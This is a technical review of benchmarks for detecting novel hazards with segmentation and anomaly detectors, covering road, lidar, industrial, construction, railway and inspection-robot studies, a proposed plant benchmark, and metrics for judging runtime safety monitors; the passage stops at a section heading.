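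Entropy after outlier exposure wrongly flagged under 1% of road pixels at 95% recall. But when Chan and colleagues counted obstacles, requiring an overlap score above one half, it missed 177 of the 388 and raised 158 false alarms. They used the threshold with the best pixel F1 score, which a plant operator could not calculate without labelled pictures of the hazard.

In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in which a detector has to outline every unknown object separately. They relabelled both *SegmentMeIfYouCan* sets and the real photographs in Fishyscapes. The 262 regions on the anomaly track became 739 objects, partly because some pictures show flocks of sheep. The merged pair of boxes would fail this test, because an overlap of 0.48 is below the lowest threshold of 0.5.

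The best of three methods, UGainS, picks points in areas with a high RbA score and passes them to Segment Anything, the predecessor of SAM 2, which draws the outlines. UGainS had an average precision of 0.25, calculated over objects rather than pixels. For objects smaller than 1,000 pixels it was 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the runner-up, Mask2Anomaly. Separate outlines help a car predict where each sheep will go, but they matter less for a spill, which has no individual parts.

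### The leading methods in 2026

Pixel scores have improved greatly since 2021. The table combines the launch result for maximum softmax probability with results collected in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The second paper's method is called VL-Anomaly. Each pair of numbers is AP followed by FPR95.

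| Method | Training with stand-ins | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 0.28 / 0.720 | 0.16 / 0.166 |
| PixOOD | no | 0.69 / 0.543 | 0.89 / 0.003 |
| RbA | yes | 0.91 / 0.116 | 0.92 / 0.005 |
| VL-Anomaly | yes | 0.95 / 0.035 | 0.91 / 0.006 |
| MultiShiftSeg | yes | 0.92 / 0.049 | 0.95 / 0.001 |
| UNO | yes | 0.96 / 0.020 | 0.93 / 0.002 |
| LARAD | yes | 0.97 / 0.025 | 0.91 / 0.001 |

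None of the top methods relies on uncertainty alone. UNO adds an extra class, trained on stand-ins, to Mask2Former and combines its score with the model's uncertainty. LARAD builds on DINOv2 features, trains on stand-ins, and uses a map of one minus the maximum probability to direct a second stage towards suspicious areas. Mu and colleagues tested replacing this map with a blank one that marked every area as suspicious. On RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 photographs, AP fell only from 0.941 to 0.933, although FPR95 rose from 0.040 to 0.056. Training on pasted COCO objects alone lowered AP more, to 0.894, so the choice of training examples mattered more to AP than the uncertainty map did.

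Some of LARAD's examples are familiar objects in the wrong place. The team cut items such as rubbish bins out of the background of Cityscapes scenes and put them on the road, so that they could not be detected by a strange texture. Adding these pictures raised AP from 0.921 to 0.941. A plant team could do something similar by moving toolboxes from shelves to walkways in its own photographs. The method still raised false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains, which had not appeared in training.

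VL-Anomaly adds CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. According to He and colleagues, purely visual methods often flag unusually coloured sky or trees, and VL-Anomaly uses the names of the known classes to suppress these alarms. It scored higher than Mask2Anomaly on the anomaly track, with an AP of 0.95 against 0.89. On the obstacle track it scored lower, with 0.91 against 0.93, perhaps because most of the sky and trees are outside the scored area.

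Large pretrained models do less well without being adapted to the task. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AP of 0.50 and an FPR95 of 0.62 on RoadAnomaly for its own method. It also lists OoDDINO, which adds a general object detector, at an AP of 0.95 on that set, while Mu and colleagues list it at 0.87. Because published figures for the same method differ this much, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

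### Scoring the whole picture

PixOOD compares the DINOv2 features of each image patch with stored prototypes of the known classes. It needs no stand-ins for novel objects, which would make it attractive for a plant. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested a small version on LostAndFound. AP was 0.87 and FPR95 was 0.02 when they scored only the road region. When they scored the whole image, AP fell to 0.002, barely above the 0.001 that random scores would give, and FPR95 rose to 0.70.

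The whole-picture figures may be too pessimistic. The team describes the labels as complete, but Chan and colleagues note that LostAndFound has labels only for the road and the objects on it, so some of the "false" alarms could be real, unlabelled objects beyond the kerb. Such objects can hardly fill 70% of a street scene, though, so most of the alarms are probably false.

A car can solve part of this problem by ignoring everything off the road, as in the video study by Shoeb and colleagues. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds a road mask into its detector and uses CLIP to check suspicious regions within that mask.

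de Martino and colleagues also tested PixOOD on 1,800 railway images with artificial obstacles, and scored the full frame. The best AP was 0.57, with an FPR95 of 0.30, at a width of 1,792 pixels. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels let one version run at 75 frames a second on a small onboard computer, but its AP was 0.40. The version that had done best at full width fell to 0.11, because each of its patches then covered too much of the scene to show small obstacles. A robot with a limited computer may have to make the same trade between speed and the smallest hazard it can detect.

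### ISSU: new places, cameras and light

Many road test sets show tidy, almost empty streets in daylight. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025) present ISSU, a set of images from crowded Indian roads. It has 3,436 training images without unknown objects, 980 test photographs, and 1,140 labelled frames from dashcam clips. The unknown objects include tyres, animals, rope, piles of sand and deep potholes, all on the road or within two metres of it.

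Researchers can train a detector on the Indian images or on Cityscapes and then test it on the photographs or the dashcam frames. This separates the effect of a new place from the effect of a cheaper camera, although the dashcam clips also come from different drives. The test images also have labels for the 19 known classes, so researchers can measure ordinary segmentation in the same run.

The next table shows FPR95, in per cent, when only the road and the unknown objects count. EAM is another detector based on Mask2Former.

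| Method | Indian training, photographs | Indian training, dashcam | Cityscapes training, photographs | Cityscapes training, dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, no stand-ins | 4.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| RbA, no stand-ins | 77.5 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| RbA, with stand-ins | 1.7 | 33.7 | 68.9 | 87.9 |
| EAM, with stand-ins | 1.6 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 98.3 |
| UNO, with stand-ins | 1.2 | 92.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

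UNO, one of the best methods on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, flagged over 90% of the road when either the place or the camera changed. Outlier exposure was probably not the cause, since RbA did even worse without it. The changes barely affected PixOOD. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* attributes the smaller effect of a new place in this test to roads looking similar everywhere. When the test covered the whole scene, PixOOD's AP was 0.20 even with Indian training images, compared with 0.79 for RbA with stand-ins.

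The rates above 90% arose because some unknown pixels scored as low as ordinary things. When trained on Cityscapes and scored on the whole scene, UNO and RbA caught about 80% of the unknown pixels in the photographs while flagging at most 15% of the familiar ones. To reach 95% recall, the threshold had to drop low enough to catch most of the rest, and at that level it also flagged nearly all the familiar pixels. As with the puddle confidently labelled as floor, no threshold would have separated these low-scoring pixels from their surroundings.

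In the joint test of known and unknown classes, such a threshold made segmentation of the known classes much worse. When UNO was trained on Indian data, its mIoU for those classes on dashcam frames was 0.59 without alarms and 0.10 at the threshold for 95% recall. A threshold that flagged only 5% of familiar pixels kept the mIoU at 0.55 and still caught 85% of the unknown pixels. An engineer would probably choose the second threshold and look for another way to catch the remaining 15%.

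Poor light had a similar effect. For RbA with stand-ins and Indian training, FPR95 on the photographs rose from 3% by day to 74% in night, rain, fog or dawn scenes, while AP fell only from 0.80 to 0.75. There were only 132 such photographs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Because AP averages over all recall levels, it can stay high even when a detector fails at the high recall that safety requires.

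UNO's object F1 score also varied with object size. It was 0.29 for the smallest of four size groups, 0.78 for the second largest, and 0.68 for the largest, whose objects detectors often outlined incompletely. AP and object F1 ranked the methods similarly, so pixel scores are a reasonable way to choose between detectors. But they poorly predict how many objects a detector will find. On the photographs, the best AP for whole scenes was 0.79, while the best object F1 was 0.28.

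### STU: laser scans

Laser scanners work in the dark and measure distance directly, but they return few points from small objects. In the STU dataset, a scan has about 100,000 points, and an unknown object often has only a few dozen. The dataset has 70 sequences with unknown objects, 68 of them staged. Nekrasov and colleagues evaluated detection methods on objects within 50 metres that had at least five points. The methods used networks with the same basic design.

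| Method | AUROC | AP | FPR95 | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of three | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 17% |
| Maximum logit | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 26% |
| Extra class for unlabelled things | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 18% |
| RbA | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 24% |
| MC dropout | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 2% |

An object counted as found if the overlap was at least half. The maximum logit found more objects than the ensemble, but the published scores imply roughly 90 false objects for each one found, against about 12 for the ensemble. The ranking reverses the launch results on photographs, where the ensemble was far behind. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that single networks were confident about unknown objects in the scans but in different ways, so their disagreement was informative. In one scan, a network labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty.

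Even the ensemble's FPR95 is higher than the 0.40 that sampled Gaussian mixtures reached on SemanticKITTI, but the two tests are not equally hard. Unknown objects in SemanticKITTI can also appear, unlabelled, in the training scans. Nekrasov and colleagues found that networks react strongly to such objects, so they excluded them from scoring and chose test objects that had not appeared in training.

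### Carrying the results into a plant

In ISSU, training on ordinary Indian images instead of Cityscapes cut the FPR95 of RbA with stand-ins from 0.81 to 0.04 on whole scenes. Local training images should bring a similar benefit in a plant. The ISSU training images contained no unknown objects, so an operator could collect comparable images on normal rounds, but would have to use the robot's own camera and include its night rounds.

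The low error rates on the obstacle tracks are much less likely to transfer to plants. They depend on a flat surface that looks roughly the same everywhere and fills a predictable part of the picture. A plant robot crosses painted concrete, steel grating and stairs, sometimes within a few metres. A car's camera faces forward from a steady height, with road below and sky above. A method that learns this layout could fail when a legged robot tilts its camera up at a pipe rack.

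Nearly all the test objects are solid, like the COCO stand-ins, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a detector would notice spills, steam or dust. The potholes and piles of mud and sand in ISSU come closest to industrial hazards, but the published results do not include separate scores for them. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot be used to certify a detector for real roads, because no collection of this size covers every kind of anomaly.

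## What tests in industrial settings have shown

Researchers have run far fewer novelty tests in industrial settings than on roads. Most of these tests score whole images or video clips and don't use a segmentation model's uncertainty. A study of workers' hands comes closest to the imaginary plant.

### Hands beside a robot arm

*Testing Human-Hand Segmentation on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Jalayer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests segmentation uncertainty on footage of one or two people working next to a FANUC industrial robot arm, filmed by one camera beside the robot and another on an operator's helmet. The model has two known classes, hand and background, and is an ensemble of four networks, two UNets and two RefineNets. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities.

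The team trained the ensemble separately on four existing datasets of hand images, two from everyday life and two from industrial work. For the test, they outlined the hands in 320 images, with 20 images from each camera for each of eight conditions. Depending on the training dataset, the unfamiliar conditions included gloves, a second operator, unusual gestures such as interlocked fingers, and motion blur. These are all unfamiliar views of a known class, so the study cannot show whether uncertainty would reveal an object from a class the ensemble was not trained to recognize.

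The table compares an ensemble trained on real industrial images (HAGS) with one trained on everyday images (EgoHands). All the test images include loose tools such as hammers and wrenches. Entropy is averaged over the pixels that actually show hands.

| Condition | Industrial training: mIoU | Entropy | Everyday training: mIoU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
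| Two operators | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Two operators, unusual gestures | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| The same, with gloves | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Motion blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

With industrial training, the ensemble's entropy mostly rose as accuracy fell, as it must to be a useful warning. Motion blur, however, cut mIoU from 0.48 to 0.28 but left entropy almost unchanged, so the ensemble missed many moving hands with no drop in confidence. This failure is serious because a robot has little time to react to a fast-moving hand.

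The ensemble with everyday training missed nearly all of the hands in unusual gestures, confidently labelling them as background. Its entropy for these hands was about the same as for ordinary hands, or lower. Training may not explain the whole difference between the two ensembles, because the team tested the everyday one on the helmet pictures and the industrial one on the side view.

Even the higher entropies might not work well as an alarm. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 0.42 corresponds to a split of about 85% to 15% between the two classes. Adding tools to a clear workspace raised the industrial ensemble's entropy on one operator's hands from 0.19 to 0.28, about as much as unusual gestures did when two operators were present. An entropy threshold might therefore flag added tools as readily as unusual gestures. A robot also can't measure entropy on only the hands it has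 missed, because it hasn't identified those pixels as hands. Averaged over the whole image, the industrial ensemble's entropy stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 in every cluttered condition, because hands fill so little of it.

Changing the site also had a large effect. Each ensemble had reached an mIoU above 0.80 on held-out pictures from its own training collection, but none exceeded 0.50 at the robot, even in the "familiar" conditions with one bare-handed operator and no clutter. Those conditions resembled the training pictures only in what the hands were doing.

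Segmentation uncertainty has also been tested on car-plant laser scans that Petschnigg and Pilz labelled. These scans also contained nothing outside the class list.

### Robots that look for anything unusual

A robot can also search for anomalies without labelling pixels. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) presents three datasets for this purpose, all filmed with a forward-facing camera.

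| Dataset | Robot and place | Test frames | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | simulated drone in aqueduct tunnels | 57,081 | dust, wet ceilings, hanging roots |
| Factory | real drone in a factory used for test flights | 6,001 | mist from a fog machine, a tape stretched across the room |
| Corridors | wheeled robot on the underground service floor of a university | 17,971 | eight types, including puddles, cables, screws and people |

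There are no known classes, and each test frame is labelled either as normal or as one type of anomaly. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It is trained only on normal frames, so it should rebuild normal scenes well and unusual ones badly. The novelty score is the error in the rebuilt picture, which is a different signal from segmentation uncertainty.

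The autoencoder takes 64 by 64 pixel images, but the frames are 512 by 512. The team either shrank the whole frame to fit or cut small patches from a larger version and averaged their scores. AUROC depended heavily on this choice.

| Anomaly | Whole frame, shrunk | Patches at quarter resolution | Patches at full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist (factory) | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Tape (factory) | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
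| Wet ceiling (tunnels) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Dust (tunnels) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Puddles (corridors) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

An AUROC of 0.10 means that the detector scored a misty frame as more normal than an ordinary one nine times out of ten. Mist removes contrast, and the detector can very easily reconstruct a small patch of even grey. Only the version that processed the whole frame detected the change. Puddles showed the opposite pattern, because shrinking the frame removes much of their detail. An engineer would have to choose a scale, or combine several, without knowing what the next hazard will look like.

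A companion paper by Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, adds Real-NVP, a model that estimates how common a picture's compressed description is among normal pictures. AUROC was 0.86 in the simulated tunnels, 0.93 in the factory and 0.72 in the corridors.

The factory figure is less impressive than it looks because 2,812 of the 3,177 anomalous frames show mist, which the paper classifies as harmless to the drone. Only 365 show the tape, which the drone could hit. In a demonstration, however, the drone stopped and turned back at a tape that its obstacle sensors would have missed.

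The paper also separates anomalies that have a three-dimensional shape from those that do not, such as puddles, fog, smoke and wet ceilings. Even a perfect depth sensor would miss the second group, which includes many of the most important hazards in a chemical plant. A robot fitted with a laser scanner would therefore still need its camera to detect these hazards.

### Learning from known anomalies

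Operators usually collect a few pictures of real incidents over time. To test how much such pictures help, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, enlarged the corridor collection to 132,838 frames with 16 types of anomaly. They applied outlier exposure to Real-NVP by adding a loss that makes the model assign lower probability to known anomalies than to normal frames.

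Training with all 18,201 anomalous frames raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. Using only 64 raised it to 0.75, and the gains levelled off after about 1,000 frames. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the same normal and anomalous frames reached 0.73.

The team then trained the model on only some of the 16 types and tested it on all of them. Detection improved mostly for the types it had seen in training. It hardly changed for the others, apart from a small gain once training covered more than six types. Pictures of past leaks would therefore help a robot find the next leak, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to help it find a different hazard.

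One comparison in the same study does use a classifier's uncertainty. The team trained a network to recognise which of three environments a frame came from, again with outlier exposure, and used its maximum softmax probability as the anomaly signal. The AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. They suggest that many anomalies do not make the environment harder to recognise, since a corridor with a puddle still looks like the same corridor. Segmentation networks, which label pixels rather than whole frames, have the same limit.

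### Fires and puddles made by an image generator

Wozniak and Krzeszowski (2026), in *Patch Memory Bank k-NN for Semi-supervised Visual Hazard Detection*, tested a nearest-neighbour detector for indoor robots. For a new picture, it first finds the most similar normal training pictures, then compares each patch only with the stored patches from those pictures:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} \cos(f_i, f_j)$$

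Here $f_i$ contains the features of the new patch, and the sum runs over its *k* nearest stored patches. The image's score is its highest patch score. The method measures distance in feature space and uses neither a class list nor segmentation uncertainty.

The test set has 2,669 images from two runs of a real robot, the second under harder conditions. The normal images are real. The team created the hazard images by editing real ones with Grok, an AI system, using prompts such as adding a small puddle to the floor or setting an object on fire. The table gives AUROC for each run with two feature networks, DINOv2 and the much older VGG-16.

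| Hazard | DINOv2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| Box | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Cables | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Sharp shards | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Liquid | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| Fire | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| All eight types | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.73 |

Performance varied widely between hazards, which the overall score of 0.81 does not show. DINOv2 was excellent on people and boxes but close to chance on fire, where VGG-16 did much better. One possible reason is that DINOv2's features mainly describe what an object is, which doesn't change when the object burns, while VGG-16's respond more to colour and texture. A plant that chose its network by the overall score would have chosen the worse one for fire and liquids.

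Generated hazards are safe and cheap to produce, but they could bias these results in either direction. Every hazard picture, but no normal picture, passed through the generator, which also changed its size. A detector could score well by reacting to traces of the editing, as some early detectors did with pasted objects on Fishyscapes. Wozniak and Krzeszowski checked for a general shift and found that edited pictures were on average only about 2.5% further from the training pictures than real ones. The poor scores on fire also suggest that the edits did not share strong traces, which would have made every hazard easy to find, at least for DINOv2.

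A better control would be to have the generator also make harmless changes to normal pictures, and to count any alarms on those altered pictures as false.

The generated hazards may also be easier to detect than real ones. An image generator asked for a puddle will probably draw a recognisable one, with a sheen and a clear edge, but clear solvent on sealed concrete may have neither. The low scores on liquid may therefore still overstate how well the detector would do with a real leak, while the high scores on boxes and people are plausible evidence about solid objects on a floor. The real puddles in the corridor dataset are better evidence, although they too were only water.

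### Smoke and other things without edges

Smoke, steam and dust are hard to segment because they have no firm outline and the background shows through them. Even people disagree about where a plume ends. Yan, Zhang and Barnes (2022), in *Transmission-Guided Bayesian Generative Model for Smoke Segmentation*, studied this problem using images of wildfire smoke, not industrial smoke. The two known classes are smoke and background, and the test set has 400 real photographs.

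One network uses MC dropout and a random input that represents ambiguity in the image, and splits the uncertainty of repeated predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts. A second, small network learns to produce the uncertainty maps directly, so the system doesn't need repeated predictions in use. This could suit a robot with limited computing power.

The team also used the uncertainty during training. Their loss pushes the prediction for each pixel towards a clear yes or no, but less strongly where the estimated uncertainty is high. Without that adjustment, the push made the network overconfident and lowered its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, from 0.74 to 0.70. With it, the F-measure rose to 0.79. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.016 to 0.004. However, most smoke regions in the photographs are very small, so this average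 probably reflects clear background more than smoke.

The only evidence on unfamiliar things is three example pictures. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on a translucent part of one plume and especially high on fog in another picture. This is encouraging, but Yan and colleagues give no AUROC or false alarm rate for detecting unfamiliar things, and smoke is a known class. A similar model in a plant might well be uncertain about steam, but it could not distinguish a routine vent from a burst pipe.

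Dijk and colleagues show a similar example for fire from their off-road network with class prototypes. Uncertainty was high on the flames and low on the surrounding vegetation and sky, so the score located the fire within the scene. Their AUROC for fog and fire was computed on whole images, so it could not measure this.

Overlap scores suit boxes and tyres, but they may work less well for a wet floor or a cloud of dust, because two people may draw its edge differently. A detector that matches one outline would then lose points against the other, and the score would partly measure agreement about the edge rather than whether the detector noticed the hazard.

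### Building sites and working machines

For *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs via Failure-Mode-Aware Fusion*, Karnekar, Mandhane and Ramkumar (2026) collected data at two active building sites with a robot carrying a camera and a laser scanner. They labelled 506 frames pixel by pixel with 28 classes, including wet mud, ponding concrete, puddle, pit and rebar. They also released the raw recordings, 1.75 hours in total.

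The class list in this study includes many site-specific hazards. The study does not test a novelty score, but it uses the model's softmax confidence to decide when the camera can override the scanner. If the scanner detects clear ground but the camera labels the spot as an obstacle with a confidence above 0.80, the system blocks that spot. The threshold drops to 0.60 for wet mud and ponding concrete, because they are flat and a scanner cannot distinguish them from safe ground.

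The team trained the model on the first site and checked the whole system on 51 hand-picked cases from the second, of which it got 40 right. In the other 11, the model labelled rocky but passable ground as debris with enough confidence to overrule a correct scanner reading. Rocky terrain was one of the model's classes, but the model had not been trained on the second site. Confidence above 0.80 therefore did not mean a label was reliable at a new site.

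At the second site, the system correctly blocked a large puddle, but only because the model mistook it for debris. If the model had recognized the puddle, the rules would have relied on the scanner, which showed clear ground, and the robot could have driven in.

The system also marks a spot as clear when the scanner detects an obstacle there but the camera model labels the spot as flat road with a confidence above 0.40. This rule correctly removed false obstacles at ramps and speed bumps. It would also remove a real, unlisted object that the model labelled as road, and 0.40 is a low threshold for that. All the reported cases fit the class list, so they don't show how often this would happen.

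Karnekar and colleagues compare their building-site data with Complex Worksite Terrain, an earlier excavator dataset of 669 colour images with seven categories based on terrain and whether a machine can cross it. Neither dataset was made to test the detection of hazards outside its categories. Researchers could turn the building-site data into such a test by removing every training image that shows ponding concrete, wet mud or pits, then checking whether the trained model's uncertainty rises on these hazards. Removing only the labels would not be enough, because a network can react strongly to things that were present but unlabelled during training. Wet mud would be a hard case, since even a model trained with labelled examples reached an mIoU of only 0.19 on it.

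### Railways and gauges

A railway track is more uniform than a factory floor, and Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) exploit this in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*. Their network labels each pixel as railway or background. A map and the train's position show where the track should be in the image, so any pixel there that the network labels background is a possible obstacle. This tests a segmentation model's own output as a novelty signal.

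The network is deliberately shallow and bases each label on a small patch around the pixel. A network that uses the whole scene can classify a pixel as track because of its surroundings, and so confidently label an obstacle as railway. On a plant floor, a network limited to small patches would have to rely on the appearance of the surface itself, which clear solvent might not change enough to be detected.

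The test used 7,142 railway pictures with objects pasted onto the tracks. DeepLabV3, a standard deep segmentation network, had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.69 and 0.74 for two autoencoders. The shallow network did better than all three. Its training examples of "background" were whole unrelated photographs, so it could not have learned to look for signs of pasting, though such signs may still have helped it detect the objects by making them look less like track. The method also depends on knowing where the track is, so a plant robot would need an accurate map of its walkways and an accurate estimate of its own position.

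In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) used real obstacles on an 80-metre experimental track in Chengdu, filmed by a camera four metres above the ground. They trained ordinary object detectors on synthetic images. For "unseen obstacles", they used an extra trained class rather than an uncertainty score, with random shapes filled with random textures as its training examples.

The detectors found many objects of kinds that were not in the training pictures. The best detector scored 66% on a steel board and 69% on a parcel, but only 48% on a branch, which has a more complex shape. The detectors sometimes labelled parcels and cubes as rocks, which would still warn a driver. Conditions affected detection more than the choice of detector did. The best detector's score across all obstacles fell from 64% in normal conditions to 47% in artificial fog and 34% in the dark.

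Railway researchers have known about using segmentation uncertainty since at least 2021, when *Intelligent Railway Foreign Object Detection* cited earlier work that set a threshold on the confidence map of Bayesian SegNet, a segmentation network, to find unknown objects.

The closest test for inspection robots concerns pressure gauges. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) filmed gauges at an office and an industrial site and also ran their system on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They trained two networks to predict the next video frame, one on successful readings and the other on known failures such as a hidden needle. If both networks predict a new video badly, the system classifies it as an anomaly.

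Ho and colleagues' system was more than 90% accurate on 135 test videos, 53 of which showed anomalies. It uses prediction error rather than segmentation uncertainty to detect anomalies, which in these tests were glare, shadows and blur. Ho and colleagues describe these as not critical to safety because the robot reports no reading when they occur. The system can alert an operator to recheck a gauge, but the study didn't test whether it would detect a leak beneath the gauge. All the videos date from a single month, so they don't cover seasonal changes.

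### The missing benchmark

The table compares the tests by the features that matter for novel hazards.

| Study | Setting | Unlisted hazards | Labels for them | Segmentation uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalayer and colleagues | robot arm | none, only unfamiliar hands | – | yes |
| Mantegazza and colleagues | factory, corridors, simulated tunnels | staged and simulated | whole frames | no |
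| Wozniak and Krzeszowski | indoor robot | generated | coarse patches | no |
| Yan and colleagues | wildfires | none, smoke is a known class | – | in example pictures |
| Karnekar and colleagues | active building sites | none | – | confidence thresholds only |
| Brucker and colleagues | railway pictures | pasted objects | pixels | yes |
| Guo and Rambach | experimental track | staged objects | boxes | no |
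| Ho and colleagues | office and industrial site | none, only poor views | whole videos | no |

Only the railway test with pasted objects combines pixel labels, objects outside the model's class list, and a segmentation model's own output. Brief searches for work on inspection robots, railways and mines found no public benchmark that labels novel hazards pixel by pixel in a working hazardous plant. The searches did not cover nuclear sites or chemical plants, where such a dataset may exist. Mantegazza notes that no public dataset for robot hazard detection existed before those described above, and in 2023 Brucker and colleagues found no public dataset of real railway obstacles.

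A useful benchmark would start with many ordinary rounds recorded by the deployed robot's own camera, on day and night shifts and in the usual steam, glare and dirt. These training recordings should contain no hazards, and people should label the known classes in a sample of frames. The test recordings should include a second plant, because a change of site caused many of the confident errors above.

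Tests could use harmless substitutes for the hazards, such as water or another safe, clear liquid for solvent, and a fog machine for a steam leak, as in the factory dataset. The organisers should film each spot before and after adding the hazard, so that a detector cannot succeed by recognising the place. They should also add harmless new objects, such as a sign or a forgotten lunchbox, and label them separately, so that the test shows whether a detector responds to danger or to any change.

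Labels for liquids and clouds would need an uncertain band along the edge that is excluded from scoring. Results should be reported separately for each type of hazard, since an average would have hidden the fire scores above. The organisers should keep some types secret so that nobody can tune a detector to them. Synchronised thermal, gas and laser data would show which hazards a camera can't detect.

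The benchmark also needs to include enough separate hazards. If a detector catches all of 59 independently staged hazards, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of hazards of that kind, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Ten puddles filmed for a minute each would count as only ten hazards, even though they would yield thousands of frames. To measure false alarms, the benchmark needs long, continuous recordings of normal work. If false alarms occur independently, three hours without one are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one an hour. Showing that it is below one a week would take three weeks without one.

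## Judging the detector as part of a safety system

A detector could do well on such a benchmark without making the plant safer. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not reflect how much harm each missed hazard would do, how close the robot is to the hazard when the alarm comes, or what the robot does next.

A late alarm can cancel the benefit of detecting a hazard. Suppose the robot walks at one metre per second, takes half a metre to stop, and raises an alarm only after ten flagged frames, which take about a second. It therefore needs 1.5 metres from the first flagged frame. If the puddle's score crosses the threshold only at 1.2 metres, the robot steps into the solvent before it stops, although a test on single images would count the puddle as found.

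A robot's response to a detection can also do harm. Stopping is usually safe on an empty walkway, but a robot that stops in a doorway may block an escape route.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take these consequences into account. They give each outcome a safety return *S*, which is higher when less harm follows, and a mission return *M*, which is higher when the machine gets more of its work done. Let *f* be the perception model alone, *f+m* the model with a safety monitor, and *f\** a model that is always right. Averaged over the situations the machine is meant to handle, the measures are

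$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}[S_{f+m} - S_f]$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}[S_{f^*} - S_{f+m}]$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}[M_f - M_{f+m}]$$

The first two add up to the hazard that perception errors would cause without the monitor. With a good monitor, the safety gain makes up most of that total and the availability cost is low.

In the simplest version, every wrong output does one unit of harm, and rejecting that output prevents the harm. Safety gain is then the share of all images for which the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard is the share for which it accepts a wrong output, and availability cost is the share for which it rejects a correct output.

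For example, the plant robot's model might make a dangerous error in 40 of 1,000 views. The monitor rejects 30 of those views and 96 of the other 960. The first row of the table gives the result from these counts alone. In the second row, 12 of the 30 correct alarms come too late to help. In the third, 5 of the 96 needless stops also cause harm, for instance by blocking an escape route.

| Assumption | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
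|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct alarm prevents harm | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.096 |
| 12 correct alarms come too late | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.096 |
| 5 needless stops also cause harm | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.096 |

In all three rows, the monitor catches 75% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the good views. If 20 of the needless stops caused harm, the safety gain would be −0.002, so the plant would be slightly safer without the monitor.

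Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap with a simulated car that uses an object detector to detect pedestrians. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if the detector's boxes change implausibly between frames. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while faults such as smoke or sun glare affected the images. The monitor looked good when scored on perception errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But when it was scored on accidents and driving time, it prevented only half of the accidents and its availability cost was 0.80. Much of the lost availability occurred because the car never restarted after a stop, so a single false alarm ended the run.

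The measures have to be read together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the simple version to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its permitted approach path, another looked for unusual image properties such as brightness, and a third for unusual features inside the network. Together they caught about half of the errors, with a safety gain of 0.097 and an availability cost of 0.311.

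This result is less impressive because the three monitors rejected 41% of all images to achieve it. Only 24% of the rejected images contained errors, and rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of about 0.08. The monitor of internal features was more selective: 38% of the images it rejected contained errors. On the noisiest altered images, the monitor of image properties reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting every image.

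### The drone landing test

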